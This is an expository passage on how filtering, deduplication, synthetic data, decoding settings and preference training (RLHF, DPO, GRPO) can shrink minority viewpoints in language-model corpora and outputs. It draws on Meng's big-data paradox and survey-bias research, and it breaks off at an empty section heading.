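Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a filtered version of Common Crawl that many developers have reused. Its makers discarded every page containing any word from a list of about 400. Most of the words concern sex, and a few are racial slurs or terms such as "swastika". Bender and colleagues point out that the list includes "twink", a word gay men use among themselves, so the filter removes their ordinary conversation along with pornography.

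Long pages are more likely to be removed, because a single listed word is enough to remove a whole page. If one word in 5,000 on a forum is on the list, and the listed words are scattered at random, a page of 1,000 words has an 18% chance of removal and a thread of 5,000 words has a 63% chance. A community that uses a listed word to describe itself could lose most of its longer discussions, which are the most likely to contain reasons for people's views.

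*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined the text that C4's blocklist had removed and found that much of it was neither pornographic nor abusive. Pages that mentioned sexual minorities were more likely than most to be removed. The blocklist also removed text in African American English and in English associated with Hispanic speakers far more often than text in English associated with White speakers. It therefore excluded text about minorities and, as far as dialect indicates who wrote it, text by them.

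The GPT-3 developers filtered web pages with a classifier rather than a word list. It compared each page with reference texts they considered good, namely books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit. To find out whose writing such a filter favours, Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 by the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools in 552 counties. They chose school newspapers because many kinds of author write in them on similar subjects. They then rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description, training it to tell the reference texts from random Common Crawl pages. On text not used in training, it was correct 91.7% of the time.

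Articles from larger schools, and from areas that were wealthier, more urban and better educated, tended to receive higher scores. The scores did not track other measures of quality either, such as the factual reliability of news sources or literary prizes. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, the researchers estimated how each feature changed the filter's probability that a piece was high quality, holding the other features constant:

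| Feature of the piece | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Entirely about Trump and the election, compared with food | +35 |
| Entirely about sport, compared with food | +25 |
| Twice as long | +9 |
| Uses "I", "we" or "you" | −5 |

An 800-word piece is three doublings longer than a 100-word piece, which implies a score difference of about 26 points. People often state an unpopular moral view in a short comment about their own lives, and a filter of this kind would give such a comment a low score for its form, whatever view it expressed. However, the researchers did not measure opinions, and they sampled only schools that used one website template. A lower score also leads to deletion only if it falls below the developers' threshold. The loss of particular viewpoints is therefore an inference from the study's finding that the filter's scores vary with place and style.

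In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy and colleagues used the pages where website owners describe themselves to identify the owners' interests, social roles and locations. They then ran common filters over the sites and compared whose sites remained. Some quality classifiers behaved much like topic filters, and software meant to keep only English pages missed English from some parts of the world. The software can therefore drop an English-speaking author's page because it is written in an unfamiliar kind of English. The method covers only people who run a site and describe themselves on it, so it leaves out the commenters and forum members who write much of the argument on the web.

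More recent public corpora adapt the filters to each language. *FineWeb2* (2025) criticises applying nearly the same pipeline to every language and instead sets thresholds automatically from each language's statistics. Its developers also released the deduplicated data from before filtering, so other researchers can inspect what the filters removed. *DCAD-2000* (2025) covers 2,282 languages and treats cleaning as a search for pages whose measurable features are unusual. One of those features is still the proportion of flagged words. The approach avoids fixed thresholds, but it could mistake an unusual dialect or kind of site for a damaged page.

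Developers still use trained models to judge the quality of text. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) extends the method to 20 languages. Better filters fix the crudest errors, such as judging one language by the average word length of another. But someone must still decide what good text looks like, and a classifier applies that decision to millions of authors. The corpora described here are all published, and companies that keep their data private may filter differently.

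### Text by a group and text about it

A search for a minority's name can return millions of documents, hardly any of them written by its members. Defenders of breadth want the group's own views and its reasons for them, which outsiders may not provide. Bender and colleagues cite a study by Hutchinson and others, which found that gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction are over-represented in texts that discuss mental illness. A model could learn from such texts what people fear about the mentally ill without learning what a person with schizophrenia thinks about compulsory treatment.

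The same gap affects political movements. Bender and colleagues note that television and newspapers tend to ignore peaceful protest and concentrate on dramatic or violent events, so coverage of a movement may contain few of its arguments. A movement that attracts no coverage and documents itself poorly may be absent from the data. Still, a careful anthropologist may explain a small religion's beliefs more fully than any member has done online, and a hostile critic may quote the doctrine he attacks. Such documents add to the range of viewpoints covered if they state the view and its reasons accurately, but counting them as the group's own voice would overstate the group's weight in the data.

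Filters can remove text written by a group while keeping text about it. A news report on gay men's dating habits may contain no words on a blocklist, while the men's own forum contains several. After filtering, the corpus could mention the group about as often as before even though most of its members' writing was gone, so a developer who checked only how often each minority was mentioned would miss the loss.

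### People whom only the web would reach

Despite these losses, the web includes people whom a panel would be very unlikely to include. If a medical condition affects one adult in 100,000, a random panel of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including anyone who has it, and a panel would need about 300,000 members to raise that chance to 95%. A country of 50 million adults has about 500 people with the condition, and a few dozen of them can meet on a patients' forum and discuss for years whether they would want a cure or what they owe to relatives who carry the same gene. They may become far better at explaining their position than any of them would be on joining a panel.

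Small religions and exiled dissidents similarly benefit from the web. A sect with a few hundred members can publish its whole doctrine, and an exile can publish what no citizen at home could safely tell a panel recruiter. Neither needs to be randomly selected for a panel, though someone must still preserve and find their sites.

Training text can include the views of dead people, whom a panel cannot consult. Developers often add books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older works, to their web data. Khanna and Li found that about 6% of languages have a larger presence online than their shrinking communities would suggest, often because of a religious tradition, a diaspora or an archive. A corpus can therefore preserve the arguments of abolitionists and of the slaveholders who answered them. Panel members can report such arguments only if they know them, though whether the dead should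 influence a present-day system is a separate question.

Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, observe that many people do not know their text is in training data. A corpus may therefore include posts by people who refuse AI companies' surveys on principle, even the posts explaining why they refuse. This improves coverage but uses their words without their agreement.

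The evidence from Bender and colleagues partly supports this case for breadth. The older bloggers had written detailed arguments against ageism, and people had also written down their views in the forums that C4's blocklist filtered. Choices about crawling and filtering made both less likely to reach a model. The web is thus more varied than the corpora developers have made from it.

### Deduplication and machine-written pages

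Deduplication, which often deletes near-copies as well as exact ones, can substantially change the balance between viewpoints. Suppose a majority view appears in 2,000 different texts, each on five pages, and a minority view appears in 50 texts on a total of 60 pages. Before deduplication, the minority view has 60 of 10,060 pages, or 0.6%. Afterwards, it has 50 of 2,050, or 2.4%. This moves the corpus away from proportional weight and towards coverage of different views.

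Deduplication improves the training text if the copies came from spam or from newspapers that printed the same agency story. The benefit is less clear if a thousand people posted the same petition because they agreed with it, since deduplication reduces their thousand endorsements to one text. Software that keeps only one of each pair of similar texts could also discard either side of a dispute. For example, Eastern and Western churches have long disagreed over whether the Nicene Creed should say that the Holy Spirit proceeds from the Father or from the Father "and the Son", and their versions are otherwise almost identical. *FineWeb2* restores some of the weight that deduplication removes by repeating documents in training according to how many copies there were and how good the text seemed.

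Machine-written pages have the opposite effect. They add text without adding anyone's opinion, because a language model draws on what people have already written. If developers added 10 million machine-written documents to the 10 million in the example of view C, and none of them stated C, C's share would fall from 0.05% to 0.025%. Quality filters might do little to stop this, because generated articles are often long, formal and impersonal. Gururangan and colleagues found that the GPT-3 filter gave higher scores to long pieces and to those without "I" or "you".

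An estimate of how much newly published web text is machine-written does not apply directly to a training corpus, which may include many years of older crawls. Detectors also make mistakes. A detector that catches 90% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones would flag 10% of a collection in which only about 6% of pages are machine-written. A developer who deletes every flagged page would then remove human writing too, and would remove a larger share of second-language writers' work if the detector errs more often on their prose.

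The more serious worry is training models on other models' output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, then trained each successor on text generated by the model before it. Rare content tended to disappear first, and the output later became narrower and less accurate.

The panel arithmetic explains part of the reason. Suppose each model reproduces the proportions of its training data perfectly and generates 10,000 documents for its successor, and that C begins with 0.05% of the text, or five documents on average. The chance that a single round contains no C at all is (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7%. But the number of documents that state C varies from round to round, and once it reaches zero it stays there, because each model learns only from the previous model's documents. The chance that C has vanished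 is about 21% after five rounds and 42% after ten.

This calculation, like the main experiment, assumes that each generation's text replaces what came before. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) added the generated text to the original human text instead, and the steady deterioration did not occur. Accumulation is closer to how the web grows, and developers can also keep old crawls. If the original documents stay in the training text, C cannot drift to zero. But Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) show in *Strong Model Collapse*, using simplified mathematical models, that even a small fraction of synthetic data can prevent further gains from a larger training set.

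Keeping old text protects only the viewpoints that people had already written down. When someone first works out a position in 2026, the few human statements of it enter a web that already contains a great deal of generated text. The crawler must still collect them, and the filters must keep them.

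## Can the size of the web make up for its skew?

Moderate losses at each stage can leave a viewpoint with a quarter of its proper share of a web corpus. The size of the corpus reduces errors that come from chance but does not correct this skew, so it makes a developer more confident in the wrong figure. Size alone is therefore no reason to expect a better picture of opinion from the corpus than from a panel.

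### Meng's identity

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how far size can compensate for skew. Suppose a population has *N* people and the data record *n* of them, a share *f* = *n*/*N*. Give each person a value *X*, which is 1 if she holds a certain view and 0 if she doesn't, so that the average of *X* is the share of people who hold the view. Give her a second value *R*, which is 1 if the data record her and 0 if they don't. Then

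average in the data − average in the population = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here ρ is the data defect correlation, the correlation between holding the view and being recorded in the data. It is zero if the two are unrelated and negative if holders are less likely than others to be recorded. The second term, which depends on the quantity of data, is about 10 when the data cover 1% of the population, 1 when they cover half, and zero when they cover everyone. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of *X*, which measures how divided the population is. For a view held by a share *p* of people, it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is at most 0.5.

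The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds however people came to be in the data. The average among recorded people is the population average of *R* × *X*, divided by *f*. Subtracting the population average of *X* leaves the covariance of *R* and *X*, divided by *f*. That covariance is the correlation of *R* and *X* times their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Substituting these gives the formula.

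The effective sample size follows in one more step. A random sample of *m* people from a large population has a mean squared error of about σ²/*m*. Squaring the identity gives the skewed data's error as ρ² × (1 − *f*)/*f* × σ². The two are equal when

*m* = *f*/(1 − *f*) ÷ ρ²

Meng considers a correlation of 0.05, which most researchers would call tiny, in data on half of all eligible US voters, about 115 million people. With *f* at one half, the formula gives 1 ÷ 0.0025 = 400, so the data are as informative as a random sample of 400 people.

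The result is easier to believe given how small the correlation is under random selection, typically around 1/√*N*, which for the American electorate is less than 0.0001. When people decide for themselves whether to answer a survey or write a blog, nothing ensures that the correlation stays near that level.

### What 2.3 million voters were worth

Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed, very roughly, that all the polls together had reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. To estimate the correlation, he compared state figures from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey, with the actual votes. The correlations for voting for Donald Trump centred close to −0.005.

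When *f* is 1%, *f*/(1 − *f*) is 1/99, and dividing that by 0.005² gives about 400. A random sample of 400 has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Treating the 2.3 million as a random sample would give a margin of 0.06 points.

A small difference in behaviour between Trump voters and other voters could produce this correlation. In a tied race, it would arise if pollsters recorded 9.5 of every 1,000 Trump voters and 10.5 of every 1,000 others. The polls would then put Trump at 47.5% instead of 50%.

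The figure of 400 is more an illustration than a measurement, because it combines a guess about all the polls with a correlation from one survey. If the correlation were −0.001, the effective sample size would be about 10,000. The same survey's correlations for Hillary Clinton's voters centred around zero, which was possible because respondents could also be undecided or prefer someone else. A source may therefore be accurate on one question and misleading on another, so a web corpus that gets opinion on taxation about right could be badly wrong on euthanasia.

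### Three surveys of vaccination

Elections and vaccination are among the few cases in which researchers can later check a survey against the truth. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares three online surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| | Facebook survey | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
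|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | about 250,000 a week | about 75,000 a wave | about 1,000 a wave |
| Source of respondents | active Facebook users | households with a known phone number or email address | a standing panel recruited by post from home addresses |
| Share of invited people who took part | 1% | 6–8% | 50% |
| Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

Harvard's *2 early vaccination surveys worse than worthless thanks to ‘big data paradox’* reports that the Facebook survey put vaccine uptake at 70% when the official figure was 53%. A random sample of about nine people would typically be off by the same 17 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the survey's effective sample size was already below 10 in April. By contrast, the Axios–Ipsos survey's 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of its 11 waves.

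All three surveys weighted their answers by age and gender. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and it under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. The lack of education weighting cannot fully explain the errors, because the Census survey weighted by both education and race and its estimate was still 14 points too high. The official count may also have had errors, but the researchers found the same pattern after allowing for errors of 5% and 10%.

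The Axios–Ipsos organisers also gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home. In one March wave, 21 of the 995 respondents were in this group. About 64% of them were hesitant about the vaccine, compared with 30% of the rest. The group is too small for a precise figure, but a difference that large suggests that people who are offline, and so absent from the web, can hold quite different opinions from people online.

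More responses collected the same way would not have helped the Facebook survey. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) simulates a skewed sample of people's ratings of AI answers, in which answers that participants had rejected were selected about twice as often as the others. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time. When the sample was 5% of the ratings, the correlation between a rating and whether it was selected was only 0.029, but by Meng's formula the sample was still only as accurate as about 63 ratings chosen at random.

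### Measuring a share and finding a view

Meng's result is about averages, such as the share of people who hold a view. It therefore undermines the use of the web to measure how common a view is, but it doesn't show that any view is missing from the web.

Suppose one American in 10,000 had a particular objection to vaccines, and these people were only a quarter as likely as others to answer the Facebook survey. Its 250,000 weekly responses would still include about six of them on average, with about a 0.2% chance of including none. A random sample of 1,000 would miss the objection about 90% of the time. The skewed responses would be as good as 62,500 random ones for finding this objection, though fewer than 10 random responses would have measured vaccine uptake as accurately.

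Size can therefore make up for skew when the question is whether a view appears at all, provided the people who hold it have some chance of being recorded. Meng's index of data quality doesn't cover this question. If holding the view is coded as 1 and not holding it as 0, someone holds the view when the maximum is 1, and Meng notes that nobody has yet worked out how to define the index for maximums.

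Even as a measure of proportions, the web is less inaccurate for rare views than for common ones. The table assumes that people who hold each view write a quarter as much as other people, as in the example of view C, and that the corpus is so large that chance has no effect.

| Share of people who hold the view | Share of documents that state it | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|
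| 30% | 9.7% | 5 people |
| 5% | 1.3% | 35 people |
| 1% | 0.25% | 177 people |
| 0.2% (view C) | 0.05% | 888 people |

For view C, the corpus is off by 0.15 percentage points. A random panel of 500 is typically off by 0.2 points, because it usually contains zero, one or two people who hold the view. The corpus therefore gives a better estimate of C's share, even though it under-represents C by three quarters. But neither source is much use for giving a view this rare its proper weight. Random panels are clearly better for views that several people in a hundred hold.

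### From people to documents

Meng's identity counts each person once, but a web corpus may contain thousands of documents by the same author. His weighted version can be adapted to the web by setting each person's weight to the number of documents they wrote. In the earlier forum example, where 100 of 1,000 users write 80% of the posts, the uneven posting makes the error about 2.5 times as large for a given correlation, assuming the users are a small part of the population.

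That forum's effective sample size of 155 was calculated the traditional way, which adjusts only for unequal weights. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that this measure does not account for any remaining link between people's opinions and their inclusion in the data. If the forum's heavy posters are also unusually conservative, the forum is a less accurate guide to how conservative the population is than a random sample of 155 people would be.

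The identity also assumes that the data record each person's view correctly. A survey respondent may lie, but a web page's author may also be joking, quoting an opponent or writing for pay.

The greatest obstacle is that nobody knows the correlation for moral views on the web. Researchers can't estimate it from the corpus alone, because it depends on how people in the corpus differ from people outside it. Meng could calculate it for the 2016 election only after the votes had been counted, and there is no comparable count of people who think eating meat is wrong. A good random survey could supply a benchmark for some questions, but a developer who had one would not need the web to measure proportions on those questions.

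On a question that divides people evenly, a random panel of 1,000 is typically off by 1.6 percentage points. A web corpus would be more accurate only if the share of documents taking each side came within 1.6 points of the share of people on that side. The web may be that accurate on some questions, but a developer can't tell which ones.

Replacing the corpus with a model trained on it does not avoid the problem. Some researchers ask language models to answer surveys as if they were members of the public, and can generate as many answers as they like. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which 40% of people would answer yes but 60% of the model's answers are yes. By the measure used here, the model is worth six people. With 18 or more simulated answers, the interval calculated from them no longer contains the true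 40%.

They propose testing a model on questions that real people have already answered, and finding the largest number of simulated answers at which the confidence intervals built from them still contain the human average often enough. That number estimates how many human respondents the model can stand in for. When they tried this on a survey of social opinions and an educational test, the number varied a good deal between models and subject areas.

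### Volunteer panels are skewed too

Any panel whose members choose whether to join has a data defect correlation. *nonprobsvy* (2025), a paper on software for analysing such data, classes opt-in web panels with social media because the selection mechanism is unknown in both. Meng's figure of −0.005 came from a survey that recruited most of its respondents from opt-in panels. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) also warns that a larger sample does not remove selection bias from the human data that developers use to align AI systems.

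Suppose an organiser recruits 1,000 volunteers with the same skew as the 2016 polls, so that a side with 50% support makes up 47.5% of the panel on average. Given both bias and random error, this panel is about as accurate as a random sample of 286 people. The polls, with 2.3 million respondents, were about as accurate as a random sample of 400. A volunteer panel as skewed as the web is therefore slightly worse than the web for measuring proportions, and much worse for finding rare views. Its one statistical advantage is that its margin of error, about 3 points, is wide enough to include the 2.5-point bias, unlike the polls' margin of 0.06 points.

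A panel measures proportions better than the web only if its members are better selected, and balancing them on a few known features may not be enough. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies Meng's framework to a poll on the 2024 presidential election. The poll's organisers had matched the sample to the population, but the paper reports that non-response bias remained.

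Bradley and colleagues also warn against concluding that smaller surveys are better. They checked three more online polls, and two of them, with about 2,000 and 30,000 respondents a week, underestimated vaccine uptake. They suspect that the questions caused part of the error. One poll asked people about their plans for when the vaccine became available and listed "already received" as the last option. When the polling company YouGov tested two wordings of its own vaccination question, the results differed by about 14 points, nearly as much as the error in the Facebook survey.

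## What does training do to a viewpoint that is present but rare?

View C makes up 0.05% of the web documents on its question if its holders write a quarter as much as other people. Training a model to predict text can preserve C in contexts where it is common. Later steps, in which the model must settle on one answer and learn which answers people prefer, usually reduce C's share much further. Researchers call it amplification when the majority view's share of a model's answers exceeds its share of the training data.

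### Predicting text

During training, the model incurs a loss of −ln *q* at each step, where *q* is the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose a share *p* of the documents with a certain opening go on to state C, and the model gives C a probability of *q*. Its average loss is then

−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

The derivative is zero when *q* = *p*, so an ideal predictor matches the frequencies in its data. Ignoring C altogether would make the loss very large, because −ln *q* grows without limit as *q* approaches zero and some documents state C.

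How often a model states C depends on how the text opens. Suppose that 4,000 of the 5,000 documents that state C come from one forum, which has 8,000 documents on the question. An ideal model would give C a probability of 50% after an opening in the forum's style and about 0.01% after any other opening. Someone who writes like a member of the forum might therefore get C without asking for it, while almost nobody else would see it. This example doesn't show whether an instruction could have the same effect as the forum's style.

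A real model has to learn to recognise the forum's style first, and this improves its predictions very little overall. A model that gave C a probability of 0.05% everywhere would have an average loss of about 3.8 on the forum's documents, compared with 0.7 for a model that recognised the forum. But the forum supplies only 0.08% of the documents on this question, so recognising it would reduce the average loss across all of them by 0.0025.

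### Common patterns come first

Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that reduces the total loss fastest. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) explain why this favours majority patterns at first. They split the total loss into a part from the majority's examples and a part from the minority's. When the minority's part is small and changes gently, almost any step that reduces the total also reduces the majority's loss. The exceptions occur only near points where the majority's loss is level. Steps there reduce the minority's loss but are tiny, so the model can take a long time to learn the minority's patterns. A developer who sees the total loss level off may stop training before then.

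The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. They kept 1%, 10%, 30% or 80% of the 5,000 training photos in one class, and all 5,000 in each of the others. They recorded when a network reached 90% accuracy on the training photos overall, and how much more training it needed to reach 90% on the rare class.

| Rare class's share of pictures | Extra training, network with 0.5 million parameters | 11 million parameters | 42 million parameters |
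|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 450% | 292% | 145% |
| 1.1% | 275% | 164% | 90% |
| 3.2% | 166% | 113% | 64% |
| 8.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 11-million-parameter network got almost no examples of the rarest class right during the first 60 or so passes through the data. The delay depends on more than rarity. In US census records, where high-income women made up 3% of the training data, a network needed 416% more training to reach the same accuracy on them. In satellite images with a minority of about the same size, the figure was 45%.

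Larger networks needed less extra training, which is encouraging for language models with billions of parameters. But developers usually train a language model on most web pages only once or a few times, far fewer passes than these networks got. Bachoc and colleagues studied only image and tabular data, and a rare moral view may be easier or harder to learn than a rare kind of picture. Still, their work gives a reason to expect that a language model could learn the usual arguments on a question long before it learned C's, even with C in its training data.

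### Choosing one answer

Even a model that has learned the right frequencies may never state a minority view, because of how software chooses the model's words. If a model gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B 10%, software that samples from those probabilities will produce B in about one reply out of ten, but software that always picks the most likely answer will never produce B, even if the probabilities are 51% and 49%.

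Developers can also choose something in between with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*t*, where *t* is the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, turning 9:1 into 81:1, so B appears in 1.2% of replies. Rarer answers lose a larger proportion of their share. At a temperature of 0.7, an answer that starts at 10% falls to 4.2%, less than half its original share, while one that starts at 0.05% falls to about 0.002%, a twenty-sixth of its original share.

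Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect, but they also make odd words more likely throughout a long reply. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that a model's two-sentence stories about a doctor became more varied at a temperature of 1.4, but also contained many strings that were not words. Unlike preference training, which changes the probabilities inside the model, these settings leave the model itself unchanged, so a developer can recover B by changing them back.

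### Preference training

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model that predicts people's preferences is called a reward model, and it gives each answer a score *r*. Developers usually assume that the share of people who prefer A to B is

exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B))

In the Bradley–Terry model, if 90% of raters prefer A to B, the odds are 9:1, so A's score is higher than B's by ln 9, or about 2.2.

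Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. For a single prompt, the training maximises

Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))

Here π₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives to answer *y*, and π(*y*) is the probability after training. The second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if training changes nothing, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the derivative *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) − β has the same value for every answer at the maximum. Rearranging gives

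π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

Suppose the base model gives A and B probabilities of 90% and 10%, 90% of raters prefer A, and β is 1. Training multiplies the starting odds of 9:1 by exp(ln 9), which is 9. The new odds are 81:1, and B falls from 10% to about 1.2%. Neither the text nor the raters understated B's support, but training counted B's minority status twice. (In practice the starting model has usually had some training on demonstrations already, which may have changed its odds.)

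The table shows how B's final share depends on β and on the starting model, with 90% of raters preferring A throughout.

| β | B's share if the model starts at 90:10 | B's share if the model starts at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2% | 44.5% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 31 billion | 1 in 3.5 billion |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. They show that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same ideal result as training with one. In their example, when 80% of raters prefer one answer and β is 0.1, the trained model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

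### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case, in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences, "preference collapse". They point out that without a penalty for moving away from the original model, even a 51:49 split among raters would lead an ideally trained model to give the majority's answer every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also says that collapse happens without the penalty, and *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) says developers commonly add it to keep some of the model's original variety.

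Yet Xiao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues both blame the penalty for the loss of minority views. The table shows how the two accounts are compatible. A stronger penalty keeps B closer to its starting share, so B does better with a penalty than without one. But the penalty preserves the starting model's proportions rather than the raters', and at the usual settings it is too weak to preserve much of either.

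Xiao and colleagues also show that the bias remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. A developer could therefore recruit an excellent panel, measure its 90:10 split exactly, and still train a model that almost never gives the minority's answer. Avoiding this requires a different training objective, and both groups of researchers propose one.

These calculations describe where ideal training ends, which real models may not reach. Developers can stop training early, but Xiao and colleagues note that this reduces the bias without eliminating it. In their experiments, standard training left two small models with KL divergences of 2.23 and 1.16 from the reward model's preferences, where zero would be a perfect match. Their alternative reduced these to 1.57 and 0.68. They also cite a 2023 study in which Santurkar and others found that language models often gave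 the dominant opinion a probability of more than 99%.

Some sharpening may be useful, because people make mistakes when comparing answers. Slocum and colleagues used a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error. If B's 10% came from careless clicks, removing it would be an improvement, but careless clicks and considered dissent look the same in the data. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a setting between standard training and exact proportionality worked best.

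### When raters prefer the rare answer

The same formula can make a rare view more common. Suppose C starts with a probability of 0.05%, but 90% of raters prefer C's answer once they read it. With β at 1, C rises to about 0.45%. With β at 0.1, the model would give C's answer almost every time. Some views are rare because few people have come across the argument for them, and a panel that found the argument convincing could make such a view the model's usual answer.

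For that to happen, raters must see C's answer. If developers draw both answers in each comparison from the model's own output, only about one pair in 1,000 will include C. If the starting model gives C zero probability, the formula leaves it at zero whatever its score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* adds that the reward implied by DPO is unreliable for answers that have very low probability under the starting model. The breadth of the web corpus therefore still matters when a panel makes the final choice, because the corpus affects which answers the panel judges.

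### What reward models favour

Raters influence the language model through the reward model, which may have leanings the raters don't share. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models, mostly with data gathered in the third quarter of 2024. Elle had each model score every possible answer to survey questions, converted the scores into probabilities, and compared these with people's answers. The questions came from PRISM and from OpinionQA, a collection of US surveys by the Pew Research Center with results for 60 groups.

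The match between the probabilities and people's answers depended mostly on the reward model. For PRISM's participants as a whole, it ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is perfect. But the reward models largely matched the same groups better than others, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and were worse at matching certain religious groups and people with more extreme political ideologies. Asking the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group made very little difference.

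A reward model can closely match a group without sharing its opinions. If it gives every answer nearly the same score, its probabilities will be nearly equal and will best match the most evenly divided groups. Still, the consistent rankings suggest that switching between these reward models would not have removed the pattern.

In the formula above, the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order. Reward models that rank answers in the same order can therefore produce different language models, contrary to what Elle argues. If a reward model scores C's answer only 0.5 below the usual one, and β is 0.1, training divides C's odds by about 148. So a slight bias in the reward model can have a large effect on the finished model.

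### Eleven mixtures of opinion

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of amplification in post-training. It trained models on two groups' opinions in known proportions. The researchers took questions from OpinionQA and compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They used each group's most common answer as its opinion and kept only questions on which the two groups' answers were on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions on party, 156 on education and 104 on religion.

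The researchers used half the questions for training, each reworded in 25 ways, and held back the other half. They made eleven versions of the training data, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points and the other group supplied the rest. They then trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B.

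The five training paths used three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a given answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of one group's answer relative to the other's. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model generates eight answers and is rewarded for those that match a target. The software picks that target from one group or the other in proportion to the mixture. All five paths began with SFT. One stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used balanced data.

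For each question, Liu and colleagues checked which group's answer the model assigned the highest probability. If Democrats supplied 70% of the training answers and their answer was the most probable on 85% of questions, the amplification was 15 percentage points. The table averages the results over the three models and three comparisons. It covers the eight mixtures from 10% to 90%, excluding the even split. The highest possible average across these eight mixtures is 25 points.

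| Training path | Amplification on questions covered in training | Amplification on held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 | −5 |
| SFT, DPO | +17 | −7 |
| SFT, GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +13 | −9 |

On covered questions, all five paths amplified the imbalance in the data on average, and the two that ended with GRPO amplified it least. Amplification appeared in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, comparison and path, the exception being Qwen on education after SFT, GRPO and DPO. Training also moved the models' answers to held-back questions towards the group with more training answers, but in 43 of the 45 combinations the imbalance in those answers was smaller than the one in the data.

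Some of the amplification on covered questions comes from counting only the most likely answer. A model that perfectly learned a 70:30 mixture on every question would always give the larger group's answer the highest probability, so it would score 100%. When Liu and colleagues used the full set of probabilities instead, amplification fell for all five paths, most for SFT, but it did not disappear.

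The GRPO results seem to conflict with the theory of preference collapse. Liu and colleagues ran GRPO with no KL penalty, so in theory it should have eliminated the minority's answers. They suggest that GRPO has less effect when most of a model's eight answers are the same, because the rewards then differ little. The final stage also started from models that were roughly balanced between the groups. If training stopped partway between that balance and total agreement with the majority, the models could end up near the data's proportions. The low scores therefore do not show that GRPO would preserve those proportions with more training.

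### Reasoning before answering

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing an answer. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning in advance to support each assigned answer, while under GRPO the models wrote their own. The models then agreed with each group at a rate close to that group's share of the training data. When a group supplied 30% of the answers, the models chose its answer on roughly 30% of the covered questions.

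However, the models were nearly certain of their answer to each question once they had reasoned about it. The smaller group's answer appeared in nearly all replies to some questions and almost none to others, rather than in 30% of the replies to each. A person who asked the same question many times would probably still hear only one side. This may be acceptable to a group that cares about its overall influence, but it is little help to people who hold a minority view on a particular question.

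### Correcting a model that already leans one way

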